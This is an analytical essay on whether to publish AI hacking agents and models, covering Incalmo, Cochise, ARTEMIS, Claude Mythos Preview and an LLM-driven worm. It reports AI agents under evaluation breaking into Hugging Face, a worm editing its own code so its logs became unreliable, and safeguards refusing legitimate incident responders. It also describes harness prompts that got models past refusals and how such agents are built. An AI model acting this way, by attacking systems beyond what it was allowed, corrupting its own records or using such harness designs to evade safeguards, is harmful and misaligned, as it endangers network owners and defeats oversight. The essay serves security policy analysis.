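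Kang came closest to replying in the interview with Axios. He said many people read the work as making "really strong statements" about what agents could do today, whereas the group wanted to show trends. Later models have confirmed the trend. But a title with the words "can autonomously exploit" makes a strong statement about what agents could already do, so it was reasonable for readers to take it that way.

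The team experiment was a better answer to Rohlf, whether or not the group intended it as one. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents no description of the flaws and made sure they did not look them up with search engines, so the 42% cannot have come from copying exploits published for them. In one run, an agent exploited a weakness other than the one the researchers had in mind. Readers still had to trust the group's reading of the logs, because its members judged by hand whether each attack had worked.

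### Whether withholding helped

Rohlf thought that releasing everything would have put nobody at risk, since we should assume criminals already have similar tools. He added that secrecy deprives defenders of information they need. That is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because if the agent did little more than run public exploits, defenders would have learned little from its prompt. The secrecy did the most harm to people trying to check whether the papers' claim was true.

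In Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, Kang said he was "not sure" the case studies would help people stop threats, and recommended ordinary good practice. The results may have been more useful to policymakers. Adams reports that Kang had spoken to congressional staff and that he proposed structured access, with a limited model for the public and a less restricted one for authorised developers. Neither his advice to defenders nor his policy work required publishing the prompts.

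Withholding the prompt probably did some good in early 2024, since GPT-4's score fell so far without the prompt and the documents. But the April agent took only 91 lines of code, and its prompt was 1,056 tokens long, perhaps 800 words. The group had also published the general design and named the main software it had built on, so a competent programmer could have written a substitute. The omission would mostly have hindered people who could run an agent but not build one, and nobody has measured how many of those people wanted to run one.

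Any delay from withholding the code and prompts can only have lasted months, not years, because other teams published substitutes. Also in 2024, another team published Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises with its own agent, and by March 2025 the Illinois group was testing that agent. Other researchers later open-sourced Incalmo and Cochise, which attack whole networks.

The group could have withheld the prompts and still published more evidence. It could have released logs of attacks that used public exploits, which would have given criminals little they couldn't already find and let outsiders test Rohlf's explanation. Rerunning the April experiment with web search switched off would also have tested that explanation. Offering material on request is a partial remedy, but ordinary readers still have to rely on whoever asks for it.

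The group was soon more open about its tests. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, including programs that check automatically whether an attack has succeeded. They also conceded that the earlier experiments had covered too few tasks and types of attack to represent real conditions well. On the new set, the best agents succeeded on only 13% of the flaws within five attempts, even when given a description of the flaw. The tests differ too much to compare this figure directly with the 87% of a year earlier, but the gap supports Yang's suspicion that the earlier figure overstated GPT-4's ability.

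Because the new test was public, others could run later models on it and find its mistakes. *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects results on the test, which rose from 7–12.5% in March 2025 to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Part of the rise may come from repairs to the benchmark, whose original version had validity problems, but the repairs can hardly account for most of it.

A larger test from 2026, *ExploitGym*, measures how many of 898 real flaws a model can turn into working attacks. With safeguards disabled, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Both models are far more capable than GPT-4, yet their success rates are far below its 87%. Readers can learn very little from a success rate if they cannot examine the test, so the test set and logs are usually the last things a group should withhold.

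## Incalmo and Cochise, network attack systems released as open source

Unlike the Illinois group, two other research teams published their complete attack systems in 2025, including the prompts. Incalmo comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, and Cochise from TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna. Both systems attack networks of many machines, which is harder than attacking one website and closer to what criminals do. Because the code is public, outsiders have been able to test the systems, and tests with newer models have shown how much a harness's performance can change after its release.

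### How Incalmo divides the work

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether existing systems could attack a network of dozens of machines, and found that they mostly could not. The best was a simple harness that let a model type commands, with a prompt the researchers had written with an expert at a leading AI company. Of the tasks it attempted, 47% to 90% were irrelevant to the attack and 6% to 41% were carried out incorrectly, depending on the model and the network. The model also had too much to read. One run involved 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file names, and all of this stayed in the text the model consulted before each decision.

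The group's remedy, Incalmo, has the model choose only the next broad step, such as scanning part of the network or moving to a particular machine. Conventional programs, with no language model in them, work out the commands and run them. Other software records what the attack has uncovered, suggests routes to the target and keeps control of captured machines. Singer and colleagues took the idea from human attack teams, who plan in stages and use well-tested tools for each stage.

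The group removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered. When the model had to choose from 19 narrower actions instead of the broad tasks, the system failed on all ten networks with each of the ten models tested. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over all the work of the conventional programs, it failed on all three networks in that test. The choice of model made much less difference. With the complete system, each model succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks, and small models did better with Incalmo than large ones did without it. So most of the technical skill was in the code the group published.

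### Nine of ten networks, or 37 of 40

In its summary of the early results, Anthropic reported that models using Incalmo succeeded on nine of ten simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 machines. The latest version of the paper reports success on 37 of 40 networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. The researchers had expanded the test set, mainly by using a program to generate 30 network layouts. The later result also came from Claude Sonnet 4, while the early tests used six models.

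The 90% and 93% rates are close, and both include partial successes. In the later paper, a network counts if Incalmo obtains at least one key asset, such as a sensitive database or an important machine, in at least one of five attempts. In Anthropic's nine successes, the models compromised five networks fully and four partly. In the larger test, Incalmo obtained every key asset on only nine of the 40 networks, and at least half of them on 21. These figures pool the five attempts, so Incalmo may have needed more than one to capture everything on a network. The early figure for complete success seems to combine the best results of several models, so the fall from 50% to 23% doesn't show that Incalmo got worse.

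Still, Incalmo got something valuable in all five attempts on 28 of the 40 networks. With the same model, the simple harness partly succeeded on three networks, obtaining at most 24% of the key assets on any of them.

One of the simulated networks was modeled on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The real intruders got in through a flaw that had been public for two months, found unprotected passwords on a web server and copied personal data from 48 databases. In the simulation, Incalmo with Sonnet 4 captured a web server that gave it no way further into the network, tried another, found the passwords there and copied data from all 48 databases within 54 minutes. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4 got data from one database. Successful attacks across the whole study cost at most about $15 each in model fees.

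Nobody was defending any of these networks, and every flaw in them was a known vulnerability. Companies rarely publish details of their networks, so the researchers designed these from reports of past attacks and standard layouts. Anthropic also cautioned that the team had built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that Incalmo would need new tools to threaten real networks. The result of 37 out of 40 therefore comes from networks that suit Incalmo, and is a poor guide to how it would perform on a company network its designers had never seen.

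### Cochise before and after the newer models

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) left far more to the model. Their system, Cochise, also separates planning from execution, but language models do both. A planner keeps a structured to-do list and picks a task. An executor tries commands until it finishes the task or runs out of turns, then reports back and starts the next task with its memory cleared.

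Happe and Cito tested Cochise on Game of Active Directory, a free practice network for human penetration testers. It has five Windows servers and simulated staff, whose accounts belong to three separately managed groups, or domains. The agent started inside the network, as if somebody had already broken in. In six two-hour runs in January 2025, using two OpenAI models, Cochise took over one to three accounts per run. More than a third of its commands were invalid. Each account it took over cost $17.47 on average, which Happe and Cito compared with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing companies charge.

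Unlike conventional scanners, the agent read documents in shared folders and noticed a password in one, and it recognised that the user names came from *Game of Thrones* and proposed passwords on the same theme. But it left an average of 6.5 promising leads unexplored per run. In the journal version, which compared five models, Happe and Cito warned of safety problems that called for human supervision.

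In 2026 the same researchers published a compact new version of about 600 lines. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reports five runs of it with each of two newer models on the same practice network.

| | OpenAI o1 and GPT-4o, 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts taken per hour | 0.9 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| Model cost per account | $17.47 | $0.11 | $0.74 |
| Best result | Three accounts in one run | All three domains, in three of five runs | All three domains, in three of five runs |

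On these figures, the hourly rate rose about 17-fold with the cheaper model and 41-fold with the more expensive one. The 16-fold to 25-fold rise that Happe and colleagues cite presumably comes from other runs or a different baseline. All of these figures somewhat overstate the models' improvement, because the researchers had also rewritten the harness in the meantime. Counting accounts per hour can also exaggerate progress, because an intruder who captures a domain's central server can collect the credentials of everyone in the domain at once. And since solutions to the practice network are public, newer models may have learned some of them in training, though Happe and Cito looked for signs of this in 2025 and found none.

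The agent's improvement is harder to explain away. In early 2025 it could compromise a few accounts. By 2026 it took over the whole network in most runs, and the cheaper model did so for pennies per account.

Happe and colleagues point out that a harness's developer contributes nothing to this kind of improvement and cannot prevent it. A harness probably gains more when it leaves more of the work to the model. Cochise leaves nearly all of it, so a better model improves every step. Incalmo hands the technical work to fixed programs, which helped weak models a great deal but may hold back strong ones.

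Models have come to need the harness less. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quoted Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the Equifax simulation with only standard open-source tools. The model recognised the old flaw at once and wrote an exploit without looking anything up. Rohlf had found that GPT-4 could not do this with a different flaw. Anthropic was more cautious in its detailed comparison, reporting that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts and made no meaningful progress on five of nine test networks without the special toolkit.

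A released harness can therefore become more dangerous in use while adding less to what an attacker could do without it. Cochise still added some capability in 2026. In pilot runs on the same practice network, Happe and Cito found that a minimal harness built for general programming could make a first break-in but did not go on to compromise the network in several stages.

### ARTEMIS and a live university network

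Practice networks can't show how such systems compare with people working on a real one. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to make that comparison on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in use. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. They also ran six existing agents and their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model creates assistants for particular tasks and a separate component checks their findings.

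The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. The scoring rewarded technical difficulty as well as seriousness, and the winner had done considerable research on the network before the test began. Lin and colleagues estimated that some ARTEMIS variants cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the variant that came second may not be one of them. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that require a mouse and a screen.

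The harness made a large difference here too. GPT-5 in ARTEMIS outscored half the professionals. In OpenAI's own coding harness, Codex, it outscored two professionals, and in a research harness called CyAgent it outscored none. But on Cybench's short exercises, ARTEMIS gave GPT-5 no clear advantage over CyAgent. A harness seems to help most on long jobs, where the model has to remember what it has tried and decide what to do next.

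Lin and colleagues also ran Incalmo on the university network, again with GPT-5. It stalled during early exploration and found nothing, which they blamed on its rigid sequence of tasks. A single trial on an unusual network, made up mostly of Unix machines, doesn't show that Incalmo would fail everywhere. But the result supports Anthropic's caution about real networks, and it is better evidence of how dangerous the 2025 code is in practice than the 37 successes are.

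### The case for open release

The researchers gave several reasons, of varying strength, for publishing their code. Singer and colleagues discussed at length the possible effects on model providers, companies, security vendors, policymakers and society, and decided that the benefits outweighed the harms. They argued that companies could test their own networks more often and more cheaply. They also argued that defenders should have language models because attackers were already using them, and that dual-use security tools had historically helped defenders more than attackers.

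The history is less settled than that, because nobody knows how many break-ins Metasploit made possible. Metasploit also gained new abilities only when somebody added them, so it is a doubtful precedent for a tool that improves whenever an AI company releases a new model.

Reproducibility is a stronger reason for open release, and both systems show the benefit. Lin and colleagues discovered Incalmo's failure on a live network only because they could run it. Cochise came with full records of its runs, including the commands it issued and their output, so a sceptic can check how it obtained each account. Rohlf had wanted much the same from the Illinois group. Happe and Cito also supply software for replaying the records, because many students and researchers can't run the practice network, which needs 48 to 64 gigabytes of memory.

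Records and test networks are enough to check most claims about a past experiment, so outsiders need the harness itself only to try a new model or network. Incalmo's built-in collection of exploits has the weakest scientific case for release, because its main purpose is to make attacks succeed reliably. Without it, however, other people could not have repeated the headline result.

Incalmo could use a collection of exploits, all for known vulnerabilities, as well as those in Metasploit. This limits the harm, because a skilled attacker could already get these exploits and a well-maintained network would resist many of them. Organisations with poorly maintained networks are much less protected. Equifax lost its data through a known flaw, and many of the weaknesses in Cochise's practice network are poor passwords and careless settings, which patches don't fix.

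Singer and colleagues also told leading model providers about their results so the providers could watch for or block such attacks. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers on attack agents and found only three whose authors had told a provider about dangerous abilities. Telling providers made sense for Incalmo because only closed models gave meaningful results with it, and a provider can refuse to serve a closed model to an attacker. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Singer and colleagues from testing its GPT-5 and reasoning models.

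Such refusals are an unreliable barrier, however. In the university trial, Claude Code and another harness, MAPTA, produced nothing because their models refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same models and met no refusals. Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to the harness and its prompts. If so, publishing a harness can also give attackers a way past the provider's safeguards, and notifying the provider helps only if it responds to that harness in particular. Notification helps even less as open-weight models improve.

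### Whether defenders have used them

Incalmo has been most visibly useful to Anthropic, a model developer. Anthropic compared what successive Claude models could do with and without it, and published the results as a warning to patch known flaws promptly. This is a real defensive use, but Anthropic helped build Incalmo and would have had it without a public release.

People outside the Cochise team have used the system. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on generating attack paths for large cyber defence exercises, includes a modified version of it. These exercises train network defenders, so this use comes closest to the benefit Happe and Cito hoped for. The developers of PentestGPT, another attack system, used an earlier version of Cochise for comparison, which Happe and Cito cite as a precedent for adoption. They had no outside use of the 2026 version to report because they were only just releasing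 it.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), by other researchers, treats Cochise as the closest earlier work and describes a new harness designed to overcome its limitations, such as continuing with hopeless approaches. The new harness checks any action that would change a target machine, and the model has no control over these checks. They can prevent accidents, but a criminal with the source code could remove them, a weakness that Happe and colleagues see in any published safeguard of this type.

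None of these works describes an organisation that used Incalmo or Cochise to find a weakness and then fixed it. Companies seldom announce such fixes, so this is only weak evidence that none has happened. In January 2026 Anthropic announced work with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do, but its summary doesn't mention Incalmo. After the ARTEMIS trial, Lin and colleagues worked with the university's staff to fix the weaknesses the participants had found. Those fixes came from testing with the owner's permission, and the university would have benefited from them even if the code had stayed private.

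It is plausible that releasing Incalmo and Cochise helps defenders more than attackers, but there is little evidence for this. There is no better evidence that it helps attackers more, although attackers have used other open-source harnesses against real organisations. The documented benefits have gone mostly to researchers and to people who measure what models can do.

### Too weak to misuse

The usual reassurance that a prototype is too weak for criminals to bother with would have been fair for Cochise in January 2025, when it cost $17 to compromise an account on a practice network and got a third of its commands wrong. By May 2026 that reassurance would have been badly out of date, and developers cannot withdraw the copies of a prototype that other people have made.

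Incalmo's reassurance that it would need new tools to threaten real networks has held up better. But Sonnet 4.5 could already do part of Incalmo's work without it, so anyone who judged the danger by testing the old code would have missed what the model could do on its own.

Authors rarely allow for this. In their audit, Happe and Cito found that nine of the 54 papers mentioned how future models would affect their prototypes. Nearly all of those presented the effect as an improvement, and only two said it would also make abuse more likely.

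By 2026 Happe and Cito called the progress since their first paper "especially concerning", but they released the new version anyway. One of their reasons was that malicious people typically use ready-made attack tools instead of building their own, so a readable research program should mainly benefit researchers and defenders. This argument is weak, because a free program that takes over a Windows network is itself a ready-made tool. Their own audit describes such prototypes as deployable and easy to point at a new target.

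Their other reason is better. Cochise is so small that its results mostly reflect what the models can do, and the companies that provide the models are increasingly restricting access to those abilities. As with the Illinois agents, a competent programmer could soon write a substitute, so withholding the harness would delay few attackers for long. This is a good defence of the 2026 release, but it is less useful to an author who has to decide while models are still weak, as Happe and Cito did in 2025, when nobody could say how soon better ones would arrive. If they had kept the 2026 version private, the earlier one would still have been on GitHub, and its design made it easy to connect a different model.

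## Claude Mythos Preview, shown to the public but released only to selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic faced a similar decision about a model rather than a harness. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and published some of the evidence. But it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before similar models spread.

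### The announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It kept the model from everyone else because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

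Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described only a few, all of which already had patches. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the carefully maintained system that Ozment and Schechter had studied. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

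For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a written description of each flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed.

Withholding a model is more effective than withholding a prompt, because only a few companies could train a substitute for Mythos Preview. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in a post that day, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

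### The 32-step test

AISI, which does not sell Claude Mythos Preview, tested how well the model could attack a network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model's ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. Mythos Preview finished in three attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

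AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. There were no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers rather than on that equipment.

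Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. When AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, but that difference could easily be chance. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, and this is better evidence of improvement.

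### Firefox's 423 security fixes

The best evidence that the head start helped comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to the model. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. That is almost 20 times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5, based on figures Willison copied from Mozilla's chart.

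Mythos Preview doesn't account for the whole increase. It found 271 of the 423 bugs, and Mozilla fixed those 271 in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla says the remaining 111 split roughly evenly among bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that other models found, and bugs found with older methods. If so, Mythos Preview found about 308 bugs, and the other 115 would still have been more than five times the 2025 average. Fixes had already risen to 61 in February and 76 in March, as Mozilla fixed bugs that Anthropic had sent it and began its own searches with Opus 4.6.

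Mozilla had also built a harness that required the model to write and run a test for each suspected bug. Earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms to be practical. More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. The April figure therefore reflects the model, the harness and a great deal of staff time.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity. Few of those would have been enough on their own to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection and an attacker usually has to combine flaws. Mozilla doesn't normally build exploits to see which bugs an attacker could use. It assumes any serious bug might be usable and spends the time fixing more of them.

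Whether the fixes prevented break-ins depends on Rescorla's question of how likely criminals were to find the same bugs. The chance is surely higher than it was in 2004, since criminals may soon be able to run a comparable model on the same public source code. There is already some evidence that others find the same bugs. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's records and found 18 flaws that had patches before Anthropic reported them. In another case, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

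### How much outsiders could check

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and said that the press had uncritically repeated Anthropic's claims. He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers, Michael MacCartney, said that the publicity coincided with Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

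Anthropic had a commercial interest in the announcement, but that doesn't make it false. AISI's test is independent evidence that the model was unusually good at attacking networks, though it doesn't directly address Schneier's denial, which was about finding flaws. Neither does the model's lead on *ExploitGym*, which tests exploiting flaws and was developed with Anthropic's support. Mozilla found over ten times as many bugs with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier, but it had improved its harness in between. Schneier's denial also goes further than the evidence. As another of his readers, Chris Drake, pointed out, nobody could be sure the claim was false without the unpublished data.

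Schneier's claim is better supported if he meant that weaker models could find many of the same flaws. In its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Organisations outside the programme could therefore start looking for flaws without waiting for access.

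He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect said "trust us". Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and the hashes partly addressed his objection. By November Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. But a hash cannot show which model found a flaw or how hard it was to find. Readers must also take the dates partly on trust, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash appeared. External security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, which is a useful check but not a fully independent one.

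### Who got access first

Anthropic also decided whose software the model would examine first. Ben Van Roo, who has worked on defence systems, thought the company had taken the most responsible course available. But in *The Mythos Paradox* he objected that a private company had made the choice, and that the US government was not among the first recipients. He added that the capability could be stolen from any of the 50 or more organisations with access.

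Organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access, including power, water and healthcare companies, from over 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. By 2 June the first partners had been using the model for at least eight weeks.

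Anthropic's criteria were defensible. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Repairing a widely used program also protects people outside the project. But a hospital that runs its own unusual software benefits little from repairs to Firefox, and it had no way to appeal its place in the queue.

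The US government soon took a larger part in deciding who got access, which was hardly fairer to defenders outside the United States. Happe and colleagues note that it opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access. On 12 June it barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

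### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released a comparable model, GPT-5.5, in April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as Mythos Preview had in AISI's first test. In June, Anthropic still expected that many other companies would have such models in six to 12 months. One early rival doesn't refute that forecast, but it shows how briefly any single developer can control access to an ability.

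Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Its safeguards blocked cybersecurity work that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI also vetted security researchers before giving them its less restricted models. By early summer, the public therefore had similar models but could not freely use their hacking abilities.

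In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and every case involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The restrictions on Mythos may have worked, or criminals may not have needed it because older and cheaper models were good enough. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, so its report gives no date by which criminals had an equivalent model from elsewhere.

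### When safeguards refuse defenders

In July, after OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's responders first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

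The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left their systems. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the refusals. It had the hardware and skill to run a large model itself, which many victims of an attack would lack.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards and advised defenders to have a capable local model ready. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gave similar advice and added that anyone planning to rely on a commercial model should test it on real malicious material beforehand.

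Refusals also occurred outside emergencies. Graham Helton, who carries out authorised mock attacks, ran into new safeguards in April and wrote about them in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). Another practitioner told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and might block some legitimate work.

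Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, instead blamed the lack of a way for responders to prove who they were and get past the safeguards. She said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered one. That was slightly unfair to Anthropic, which had been verifying security professionals since the spring. But the example uses it listed in May were vulnerability research, penetration testing and mock attacks, and did not include responding to a break-in.

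### Access rules in late 2026

On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, and the lowest explicitly covers incident response. The table gives the main rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
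| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but demand was causing delays |
| Specialized | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individual applicants need government-issued identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their registration details. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized level.

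These rules would have helped Hugging Face only if it had applied before the intrusion. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, so even a two-day decision would have taken half that time. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still get refusals.

The rules suit academic research less well. An independent researcher can get only Defense access, which does not cover building attack tools. For Red Team access, Anthropic describes the evidence it wants from commercial testing firms and from company and government teams that test their own systems, but not what a university group studying attack agents should submit. A group like the one in Illinois might still get approval, but Anthropic would decide whether outsiders could study its models' most dangerous abilities.

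Some defenders can benefit from a model without direct access to it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it was putting Mythos 5 inside security products. A customer might receive a suggested patch but could not ask the model to write an exploit. This form of structured access is promising because most organisations want repairs more than they want a hacking model.

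### What early access added to the demonstration

With access to the model, Mozilla got specific bugs in Firefox and tests that reproduced them. Mozilla could have learned from a paper that models were good at finding flaws, but not which lines of code to change. In the inequality between harm averted and harm added, early access increases the share of losses that convinced defenders can prevent. It also helps attackers less than publishing a working tool would, as long as they don't get access to the model.

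The benefit was much smaller where nobody had time to make repairs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Anthropic probably misses some unannounced patches, and some reports were unchecked and may be wrong. But several maintainers, many of them volunteers, had told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

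Companies repaired their own code faster than open-source projects did, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source projects may benefit more from people and money for repairs. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for these repairs, but the credits pay for model use and don't compensate volunteers for their time.

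Early access also depends on controlling something that others cannot easily replace. Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview because, for at least a few weeks, nobody outside the programme had anything like it. Researchers who build an attack agent on an open-weight model can restrict access only to their harness and their findings.

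## The Toronto worm: what was built, measured and withheld

Guan and colleagues wanted to find out whether a small open-weight model could drive a worm at all, and then had to decide how much of the answer to make public. Anyone could already download the model they used, so when they published their worm in June 2026, they could withhold only the harness and some of what they had learned.

### Why a worm needs a small model

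A worm copies itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it, so the attacker can reach each additional victim with almost no extra effort. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

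Conventional worms are cheap but can only use a fixed list of attacks. Skilled human attackers can tailor an attack to each machine, but their time is expensive, so they concentrate on valuable targets. A worm that used a language model to plan its attacks might be both cheap and adaptable.

Such a worm needs somewhere to run its model. If it used a company's model over the internet, the company could cut it off, and the largest open-weight models need more hardware than most captured machines have. Guan and colleagues therefore chose a model that fits on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Incalmo and ARTEMIS had attacked whole networks, but they used large closed models and did not copy themselves.

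The model was small by the standards of the field, but it needed a processor with about 80 gigabytes of memory. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) misleadingly reported that it could run on "normal computers". Recent data-centre chips with that much memory cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of them with enough memory for the model. But these chips are mainly in data centres and research clusters, and an ordinary office may have none. The worm's design allows for this by letting copies on weaker machines, such as cameras, send queries to a captured machine that can run the model.

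### A network built to be attacked

The harness makes up for the small model's weaknesses by dividing an attack into stages, giving the model only the information it needs at each one and making it abandon an approach after repeated failures. It also looks up public descriptions of known flaws. Ordinary software does much of the repetitive work, including most of the copying. Copies of the worm share the passwords they find and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time.

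The researchers tested the worm on a simulated company network called FakeCorp. It had 33 virtual machines, of which 25 ran Linux, four ran Windows and four imitated devices such as a printer and a camera. Each machine had at least one planted weakness of a kind attackers exploit in practice. Some were known vulnerabilities, including those used in the WannaCry attack and the Equifax breach. Others were human errors, such as default or reused passwords.

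The conditions strongly favoured the worm. It started from a machine inside the network, every machine could connect to every other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. Nobody responded to the intrusion. The worm also received login details for at least two machines in advance, though without administrator privileges. Guan and colleagues call the open layout a worst case and say that a real company would have well-protected machines among the vulnerable ones. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that this was a "target-rich test environment".

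The worm probably also benefited from facing so few Windows machines, which most large companies use to control who can log in. When it correctly identified a weakness that would raise its privileges, it gained administrator control about 72% of the time on Linux and about 34% of the time on Windows.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. They counted a machine as exploited only if the worm gained administrator control, which is a strict test because a worm can often copy itself with fewer privileges. The worm sometimes edited its own code, making its logs unreliable, so the researchers used a separate program to examine every machine for signs of intrusion. The counts of correctly identified weaknesses are less certain, because another language model compared the worm's notes with the right answers to produce them.

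### From 954 attempts to 306 copies

The worm made 954 attempts to take over a machine across the 15 runs. The table shows how many got through each stage.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a machine begins | 954 | – | 100% |
| Worm identifies the planted weakness | 785 | 82% | 82% |
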